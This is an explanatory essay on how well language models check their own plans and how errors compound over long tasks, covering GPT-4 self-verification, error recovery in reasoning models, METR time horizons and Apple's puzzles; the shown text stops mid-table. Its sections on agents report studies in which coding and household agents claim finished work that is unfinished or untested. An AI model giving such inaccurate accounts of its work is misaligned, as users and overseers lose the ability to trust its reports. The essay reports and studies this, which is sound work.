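A model that overlooks a dependency while writing a plan could still catch the mistake by rereading the plan. But in 2023, GPT-4 judged its own answers so poorly that checking them often made its results worse. Many researchers had expected checking to help, since spotting an error seems easier than avoiding one. Reasoning models catch far more of their mistakes, but agents in 2026 still often report unfinished work as finished.

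### Why checking seems easier

A program such as VAL can check a plan with very little computation, because it only has to update the state once per action. A plan with 20 actions takes 20 updates and a final comparison with the goal.

Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Even the shortest plan can be extremely long, because a problem with *n* facts has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states and the plan may have to pass through all of them, as a binary counter does when it counts from all zeros to all ones. With 30 facts, that is more than a billion states. If a plan may have only polynomially many steps, the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard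 to find.

These results compare the best possible programs for each job, and a language model doesn't necessarily run either of them. If it has to judge the plan in one forward pass, it must work out internally what is true before each action, which is the same state tracking it needed to write the plan.

To reject GPT-4's faulty plan for the four blocks, a checker has to detect that D is still on C when the plan reaches "pick up C". The plan never mentions D, so the checker has to get this from the description of the starting state, the same fact that GPT-4 failed to account for when it wrote the plan.

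A shallow network could in principle make this check in Blocksworld, but in the cup game, checking the final arrangement in one pass is as hard as tracking the cups.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

The most detailed early test came from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, who used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. They chose three families of problems for which a program can check any answer exactly:

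- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, using as few colours as possible.
- **Planning:** solve problems from Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld.

GPT-4 wrote an answer, then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, its criticism went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's judgement with a sound verifier, which was VAL for the planning problems. They varied how much feedback GPT-4 received from the verifier. In one version it received no feedback, only the original prompt again, until it produced a correct answer or ran out of attempts.

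The table shows how many of 100 problems of each type GPT-4 solved.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Sound verifier, says only "wrong" | Sound verifier, names first error | Sound verifier, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

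Outside ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 would have done better to submit its first answer. Its mistakes as a checker, which the researchers measured separately, explain why. They also tried asking GPT-4 to reason in writing before giving its verdict.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Right rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10% | 21% | 0.2% | 4% |
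| Graph colouring | 7% | 96% | 11% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | 19% | 15% | 8% | 24% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97% | 3% | 73% |

GPT-4 judged about 80% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly, close to the 79% that a checker would have scored by rejecting every plan, since 397 of the 500 were invalid. When GPT-4 checked its own plans in a loop, it rejected nearly every correct plan it wrote and went on to write worse ones.

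State tracking can't explain all of this, because some of GPT-4's errors came from getting the problem's details wrong or contradicting its own correct result. Checking a coloured graph only requires comparing the two colours at the ends of each link, yet GPT-4 rejected almost all the correct colourings. In more than half of its 500 critiques, it referred to links that didn't exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

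When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it checked Game of 24 answers almost perfectly but used 17 times as many output tokens. The loop then solved 32 problems instead of 3. Writing out the reasoning helped much less elsewhere. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted fewer bad plans but rejected more good ones, and the loop solved 53 problems instead of 55.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback mattered little, and that most of the improvement came from letting GPT-4 guess repeatedly until a reliable verifier accepted an answer. The results support this for three of the four tasks, where 25 guesses without feedback scored higher than 15 rounds with any kind of feedback. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first faulty action raised the score from 60 to 87, while 25 guesses without feedback reached only 72. A message that block C isn't clear restores a fact the model had lost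 track of, and in Blocksworld that fact points directly to the block it has to move.

Two other papers from the period are consistent with this. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models often changed right answers to wrong ones when they reviewed their work without outside hints. Gladys Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could correct a mistake when told where it was, but had trouble finding it themselves. All three papers tested models that predate reasoning models.

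### Reasoning models that recheck their work

Reinforcement learning encourages self-checking when the reward depends on the final answer, because a model that corrects mistakes in its chain of thought is more likely to answer correctly. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples of reasoning, began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches.

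This seems to have made models much better at finding mistakes. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated Tyen and colleagues' test, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a written solution. When the solution tracked objects people were swapping, GPT-4 found the error 62% of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it 92% of the time. On a task about closing brackets in the right order, the scores were 17% and 89%. Errors in sorting words remained harder to find, with o3 scoring 64%.

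The researchers also tested whether nine open reasoning models from early 2025 recover from errors inserted into their own reasoning. Some of these models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Each model first solved a problem correctly. The researchers then cut its chain of thought at one of five points, added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or some irrelevant text, and had the model continue from there eight times.

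In most cases, the models recovered almost perfectly. The two strongest, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% accuracy even after up to five wrong steps, with time to reason between them. Errors near the start were harder to recover from, and the smallest model recovered worst.

Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait". These normally appeared in about 15% of sentences and became more common right after an inserted error. When another model rewrote the reasoning so far in a more confident style without changing its content, expressions of doubt fell to about 7% of sentences. The rewriting reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the inserted errors. It also made several models write much less afterwards, so the lower accuracy may have come from shorter reasoning as well as from less doubt.

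Recovering from a wrong step made the chain of thought 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models, and almost five times as long in Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus.

Larger and newer models are also harder to mislead with someone else's mistake. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the start of a solution to a school maths problem, with one false equation in it. In one problem, the solution gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Overall, such errors reduced its accuracy from 98% to 73%. Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% to 22%, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 99% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash didn't get worse.

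### From catching an error to approving a plan

These experiments answer much of the 2023 criticism, but they don't directly test whether a model can check a finished plan.

Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so a model could often ignore an inserted error and calculate the step again. A model's own errors tend to occur on problems that are too hard for it. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined these natural errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning models still reached the right answer after 41% of detected failures, compared with 18% for models without reasoning training. Even the reasoning models therefore left most failures uncorrected. On LogiQA2, a logic test, they recovered less often than the other models.

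A right answer also doesn't prove that the model found the error in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often answer correctly even though their written reasoning still contains the inserted mistake.

Mathematical reasoning is easier to check than a bare list of actions because it shows its intermediate results. You can see that "42 + 14 = 54" is wrong from that line alone, but a plan that says "pick up C" doesn't show whether C is clear. A reasoning model can write out the state after each action and turn one long check into many short ones, but it has to do this reliably to the end of the plan. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans with hundreds of steps, so they can evidently avoid or correct errors over long stretches in familiar domains. But on the 8-puzzle, models often presented sequences with impossible moves as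 finished solutions.

Recovery experiments leave out the mistake that hurt GPT-4 most, which was rejecting correct work. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) measures both this mistake and its opposite, accepting incorrect work, in a related task. Four coding agents, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, read a specification and wrote software to check whether a program met it. They missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the 291 tasks, rejected a correct program on 15% to 27%, and avoided both errors on only 45% to 63%. Writing a checker is harder than applying known rules to a plan, so these error rates probably overstate how often such models would misjudge a Blocksworld plan.

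A model's activations may contain more information about its errors than its words do. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.9 out of 5 for correct reasoning and 4.6 for incorrect. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as hidden awareness of errors, but the probe already scored 0.79 after the first step, before many of the errors could have happened, so it may partly have detected which problems were hard. The researchers also couldn't use the signal to correct the reasoning.

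### Stopping too soon, or not at all

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many turns. Besides judging whether a plan would work, it has to decide after each action whether the step succeeded, and eventually whether the whole task is done. Both decisions depend on what happened, so the agent may need to look at the result instead of reasoning from the rules.

In 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley created MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several language models work together. In the original data, repeating a finished step made up 15.7% of failures, and failing to recognise that a task was complete made up 12.4%. Stopping too early accounted for 6.2%, missing or incomplete final checks for 8.2%, and incorrect checks for 9.1%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also lists these figures.

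Repeating a step isn't always a mistake, since an agent investigating a fault may have good reason to run the same command twice. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the taxonomy to Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the ability to recognise a finished task separately from the ability to finish it. They tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The models saw one first-person image per step and received no signal that an action had worked. They could reread up to 20 previous turns, including any reasoning they had written, and had to end each task with a report.

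| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and reported correctly | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

Another model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal almost as often as Doubao, in 39.9% of tasks, but finished with a correct report in only 17.4%. In about half the tasks where it reached the goal, it never reported anything and mostly kept moving around until it ran out of steps.

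Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress at all. Chen and colleagues couldn't determine whether the models had misjudged the situation or were using the report to end the task. Some of the errors must also come from misreading images, since GPT-5.4 was right 72% of the time when its only job was to report something like whether a visible lamp was on.

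Telling the models when their path was blocked or an object was out of reach helped those that already reported fairly accurately. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points as it became less likely to claim success. But it got little better at achieving or recognising success, and its rate of correctly finished tasks rose by less than one point.

Agents in other settings also fail to stop or to report whether they succeeded. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot manipulation, Claude Sonnet 5 ended 70 of 75 attempts without saying whether it had succeeded, nearly always because it had used up its budget. An agent can also stop early without making any false claim. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-max was supposed to carry out a whole research project. After about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis, announced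 that this stage was complete and stopped to wait for instructions without running any experiments.

### Reporting success without a proper test

False reports are common in ordinary programming work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the record of what each agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one conversation, an agent said its change ensured that a program's database tables would exist. But the new code discarded every instruction for creating them, because each began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user hit the same error again.

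The 37% includes false technical explanations and misreported observations, so it isn't the rate at which agents wrongly said they had finished. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, and 69% of those overstated success. That share may be high partly because users easily notice when something doesn't work.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) measured false completion more directly. In one task, agents wrongly reported finishing in 21 of 56 normal runs (38%) and 37 of 56 runs with faults (66%). When completion was judged by the actual state at the time of the report, only one of the 56 normal runs was wrongly counted as finished. At least in that task, the information needed to avoid nearly all the false reports was available.

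Running tests doesn't always solve the problem, because an agent that has misunderstood a requirement can write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared agents' own final tests with hidden tests of the same work. The work passed the hidden tests in 52.9% of cases where the agent's own tests had passed, and in 47.9% of cases where they had failed. Passing its own tests was therefore only weak evidence that an agent had done what the task required.

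Sometimes the agent has evidence of a failure and doesn't act on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failures by coding agents. In at least 14% of them, a test that failed in grading had already appeared in the agent's own test output, where its last reported result was a failure.

How often agents claim success too early depends heavily on the set-up. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of runs, while 22.7% ended because the agent left out a required progress marker. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), most failures came from running out of time. Agents ended 124 runs themselves, often with plenty of time left, and their average scores in those runs ranged from 0.22 to 0.51 across models. These averages suggest that many agents stopped long before most of the work was done, although the paper says that agents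 in its "false finishes" had completed most of it.

Some agents report success without judging whether they achieved it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that two common agent designs set their status to "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. A false report from such an agent doesn't show whether the underlying model could have recognised the failure.

False confidence matters most when later work depends on the unfinished step. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine frontier models programming projects with 5 to 15 stages, where each stage started from the code the agent had left in the previous one. When agents failed, they often stopped early and reported success, having checked their work only against their own expectations. In *FeatureArc*, 45% of stages failed the hidden tests even when the agents' own tests covered every stated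 requirement, and 62% of those failures followed an earlier failure that the agent hadn't noticed.

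## How errors add up over many steps

A model can make a mistake at every step of a task, so even a very reliable model will fail often if the task is long enough. The simplest explanation for the fall in accuracy assumes that every step carries the same risk of error. This assumption fits some results well, but in several experiments the risk changed as the task went on.

### The same risk at every step

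Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and one wrong step ruins the task. Two steps then succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set *p*<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Chance of getting one step right | Steps at which success falls to one half |
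|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 |

Raising the per-step accuracy *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the achievable length ten times longer. When *p* is close to 1, this length is about 0.69/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

Success in seqBench's mazes with locked doors follows the same curve, falling roughly exponentially as the number of actions grows. For the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, this corresponds to a success rate of about 98.8% per action and an even chance of solving a maze that takes 60 actions. Llama 3.3 70B has a success rate of about 90.5% per action, which brings it down to an even chance at seven actions.

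### LeCun's argument

In a 2023 debate at New York University, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models that write one token at a time are "doomed". He reasoned that if each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The main assumption, stated on a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, is that errors are independent. In posts about the debate, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can make *e* smaller but argues that it can't remove the problem.

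The algebra is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) acknowledges, but it describes real systems only if errors are independent and permanent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun called independence a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether generation might instead correct itself.

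Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, as von Recum and colleagues found when they inserted errors into the models' reasoning. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps contain an error that ruins the result, and the number of steps at which the model has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 693.

Many tokens also have acceptable alternatives. A plan can include an unnecessary move and still reach the goal. An impossible action in the final plan makes the plan fail, but the same mistake in a chain of thought may not. LeCun's formula therefore applies better to a plan written directly than to one that follows long reasoning.

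The claim that *e* can never be zero is probably true, but it only means that success must fall at some length. For a model that makes one fatal error per 10,000 steps, that length is thousands of steps.

### Following a plan someone else has made

To test whether the error rate stays constant, researchers have to separate carrying out a plan from making one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They suspected that models failed on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles because of errors in carrying out the plan, since the models followed it correctly for many steps.

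The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn, the researchers supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and give the new total. The researchers therefore provided both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary).

The first experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, its chance would not have dropped to 50% until about turn 69.

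Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, although the task required no extra knowledge and the smaller models could already do a single step. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may contain several copies of the same mechanism, whose errors average out. Taking a majority vote over several answers from one model didn't produce the same benefit.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task continued. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just due to earlier mistakes being carried forward.

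A model's accuracy may fall over many turns because the text grows longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, one study replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone does some harm. It fell further as the share of errors increased.

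Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its history already contains some. A model trained to predict the likely continuation of a text may treat a record full of mistakes as a sign that more will follow. Increasing model size fixed the separate effect of length, but not self-conditioning. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors.

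Qwen3's reasoning versions didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern, because it rewards right answers instead of likely ones. But the set-up also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and they worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too, so the benefit may come partly from what is in the model's context. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

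Self-conditioning makes a model less likely to recover from a mistake. It begins only after a mistake, so it can't explain why error-free runs are short. The researchers also found this effect in more realistic agent tasks, including online shopping and simulated household chores.

### How far written reasoning extends the range

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model tested managed more than six words, not even DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. When they wrote out their reasoning, these 2025 models got much further.

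| Model, reasoning in writing | Steps at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | More than 100 |

If every step carried the same risk, GPT-5's result would imply about one fatal error per 10,000 steps. That is impressive for a process LeCun argues is hopeless, but addition is a relatively easy test because the numbers can be added in any order or in separate groups, unlike cup swaps. Sinha and colleagues also note that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and may have to change its plan.

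### The Deterministic Horizon

A less optimistic theory is that the error rate rises with every step, even when there are no earlier mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that a model's attention to the current state becomes weaker as its chain of thought grows. They write the error rate at step *i* as

ε(*i*) = ε<sub>0</sub> + γ*i*/*L*

where ε<sub>0</sub> is the starting error rate, γ measures how quickly attention decays and *L* is the number of steps over which it stays useful. Adding up the error rates for *m* steps gives an upper limit on the chance of making no mistakes:

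*P*(*m*) ≤ exp(−*m*ε<sub>0</sub> − γ*m*(*m* + 1)/2*L*)

The second term grows with the square of the length, so success falls faster than it would with a constant error rate. For GPT-4o, the researchers use a starting error rate of 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points per step.

The tests mainly used rows of 8, 12 or 16 items, which a model had to rearrange by swapping neighbours. The models could reason in writing but couldn't use tools, and only the final arrangement counted. The table compares GPT-4o's results with the proposed curve and with the curve for a constant error rate of 3.1%, which crosses one half at about the same point.

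| Swaps needed | Constant error rate | Rising error rate | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 39% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 21% | 10% | Below 10% beyond this point |

The rising curve fits better, as expected, because the researchers fitted it to these results using an extra adjustable number. It also did better than a constant rate in a statistical test on 5,000 puzzles. But a row of eight items never needs more than 28 neighbouring swaps. Puzzles that needed more swaps all used longer rows, so part of the decline may come from having more items to track.

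Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps. The threshold was 19 swaps for Qwen 2.5 7B, 22 for GPT-4o, 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, 29 for o3 and 31 for o3-mini. Guo and colleagues treat the reasoning models' figures as lower bounds because those models ran at medium effort.

### Whether the limit is built in

Guo and colleagues argue that the architecture sets an upper limit on this range. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a related paper with the same main title, goes further and calls the limit "architectural, not trained", meaning that no amount of training data could change it.

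The main evidence for a ceiling is a fine-tuning experiment. After training on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length, Llama 3.1 8B improved by only 0.9 percentage points on puzzles needing more than 20 swaps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model, and that larger models and datasets are needed to tell whether the cause is limited capacity or too little data.

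The theoretical support is also weak. Their theorem about attention gives a capacity far beyond what the puzzles require, so it doesn't predict the failures. They assume the rising error rate separately. Attention did become more spread out as the reasoning got longer, but by their estimate this accounts for only about 11% of the rise they need. They didn't independently measure the rest, which they attribute to a loss of attention to the most important tokens.

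Results from other tasks are strong evidence against a general ceiling of 19 to 31 steps. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 50% at 29 swaps, yet it could add up more than 100 numbers with 80% accuracy. The architecture was the same in both cases, so it can't be the only thing that determines the limit. GPT-5 has also written valid plans of over 1,000 steps. To have a 50% chance of writing 1,729 correct actions in a row, a model can average only about one fatal error per 2,500 actions.

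Those successes came on tasks where most facts are easy to update, so they don't show that GPT-5 could follow 1,729 swaps. But the theory about written steps doesn't imply a limit on the number of swaps, because writing down each arrangement keeps every step small. The range of 19 to 31 is best understood as a result for the specific models, tasks and level of effort tested.

### Half-lives for whole tasks

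Real tasks have no set number of steps, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on this measure, fits a curve to each agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. These agents can reason in writing and use tools, and the time horizon reflects planning, execution and checking together.

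Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

This is the formula for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. Here *h* is a half-life, as in radioactive decay, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

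One way to compare the explanations is to divide the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time by the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If the hazard rate is constant, this ratio is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32.

| Explanation | Risk as the task goes on | 80% length divided by 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps or a half-life | Constant | 0.32 |
| Weakening attention, with GPT-4o's values | Rises steadily | 0.41 |
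| Self-conditioning | Rises after the first mistake | No effect if the first mistake ends the task |
| Half-lives that differ between tasks | Constant within each task | Below 0.32 |

In METR's results, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is below the 0.32 that a constant half-life predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. A half-life would have put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes. Agents fail at short tasks more often than a half-life predicts from their performance on long ones.

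People depart from the formula even more. In METR's data, they succeeded on about 50% of tasks that were an hour and a half long and more than 20% of those that were 12 hours long. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would predict 0.4%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

### What repeated attempts reveal

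Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a ratio below 0.32 doesn't imply that the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task. Ord (2026) concluded from such a ratio that the risk does fall, and abandoned the constant hazard rate.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and five hours on the other half. Its combined success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about 13 minutes and to 50% for tasks of about an hour, so the first length is roughly 0.22 times the second. The risk of failure per minute stays constant within each task, but the agent does relatively well on long tasks because it can still complete some of the easier kind.

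Zhao proposes using repeated attempts at the same task to distinguish these possibilities. With a constant hazard rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. This holds even when tasks have different half-lives, as long as the mix is the same at every length. Likewise, requiring four successes out of four should make the 50% horizon four times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter.

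Agents tend to succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. In Zhao's model, this means that the risk of failure rises during a task. For five frontier models in the first release of METR's data, the results rule out a constant or falling average risk if Zhao's assumptions hold. In the second release, whether the results rule this out depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

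The same pattern would appear if the time a task takes humans were only a loose guide to how hard it is for an AI, so METR's data can't establish whether agents' errors compound at a constant, rising or falling rate. Zhao concludes that settling this requires testing the same task at several lengths.

### METR's figures in November 2026

Horizons have grown quickly. In March 2025, the longest was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work.

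If the half-life formula held, going from a one-hour horizon to a 27-hour one would mean raising the chance of getting through each ten minutes of human work from 89% to 99.6%. The comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different tasks, but it shows how modest gains in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. Under the same formula, if it had to succeed 99% of the time, it could handle tasks of only about 23 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99% horizons directly would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

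Time horizons are much shorter when a model can't write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's 50% horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is uncertain because the tasks differ from METR's and the model solved nearly all of them.

METR's estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

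The time a task takes people is also an uneven proxy for the number of steps it requires. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

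## Whether accuracy collapses at a complexity threshold

Compounding errors make success fall as tasks get longer, but some researchers report that models do well up to a certain level of complexity and then fail almost completely. Apple made this claim famous in June 2025. Some of Apple's evidence came from flawed tests. Also, when a puzzle's solution grows exponentially, accuracy can drop suddenly even if the error rate stays the same. But models still failed at some of the puzzles after other researchers fixed the flaws.

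### Matching fragments from training

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents problems as computation graphs, in which each point is a value and the arrows show which earlier values it depends on. To work out 7 × 49, you multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. You then multiply 7 by 4, add the 6 to get 34, and write 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. A graph's depth is its longest chain of dependent steps, and its width is roughly how many values you have to keep track of at once.

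The researchers tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks: multiplication; Einstein's puzzle, where you use clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet; and picking the numbers with the largest possible sum from a list, without picking two that are next to each other in the list. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

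After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy still fell sharply on larger ones. The same happened with the logic puzzles. Training GPT-3 to write out its working didn't help with larger problems, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen in training instead of applying a general procedure. In multiplication and the number-picking task, the partial calculations a problem required had appeared much more often in training for problems the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong. This is only a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier to calculate. GPT-3's written working is more revealing. The model sometimes correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit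 numbers, a size it hadn't trained on, but the working for 82% of those correct answers contained at least one error.

### Multiplication since 2023

By July 2026, most models could solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The limit had risen, but five-digit multiplication was still too hard for frontier models under the same condition.

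Written reasoning makes a much bigger difference. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits when it reasoned as little as possible and 97.8% when it reasoned as much as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less, from 20.6% to 42.2%.

The type of training also affects accuracy. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on multiplication problems, only a minority of which, such as 10% or 25%, included the intermediate steps. After next-token training, the models' most likely answers were almost always wrong. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100%.

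Dziri and colleagues argued that generating text one token at a time presents a "fundamental challenge" that writing out the steps can't overcome. That now looks wrong for multiplication, though their explanation may still be right for GPT-3, which had only learned to imitate worked examples.

### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

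| Puzzle | What the model must do | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves |
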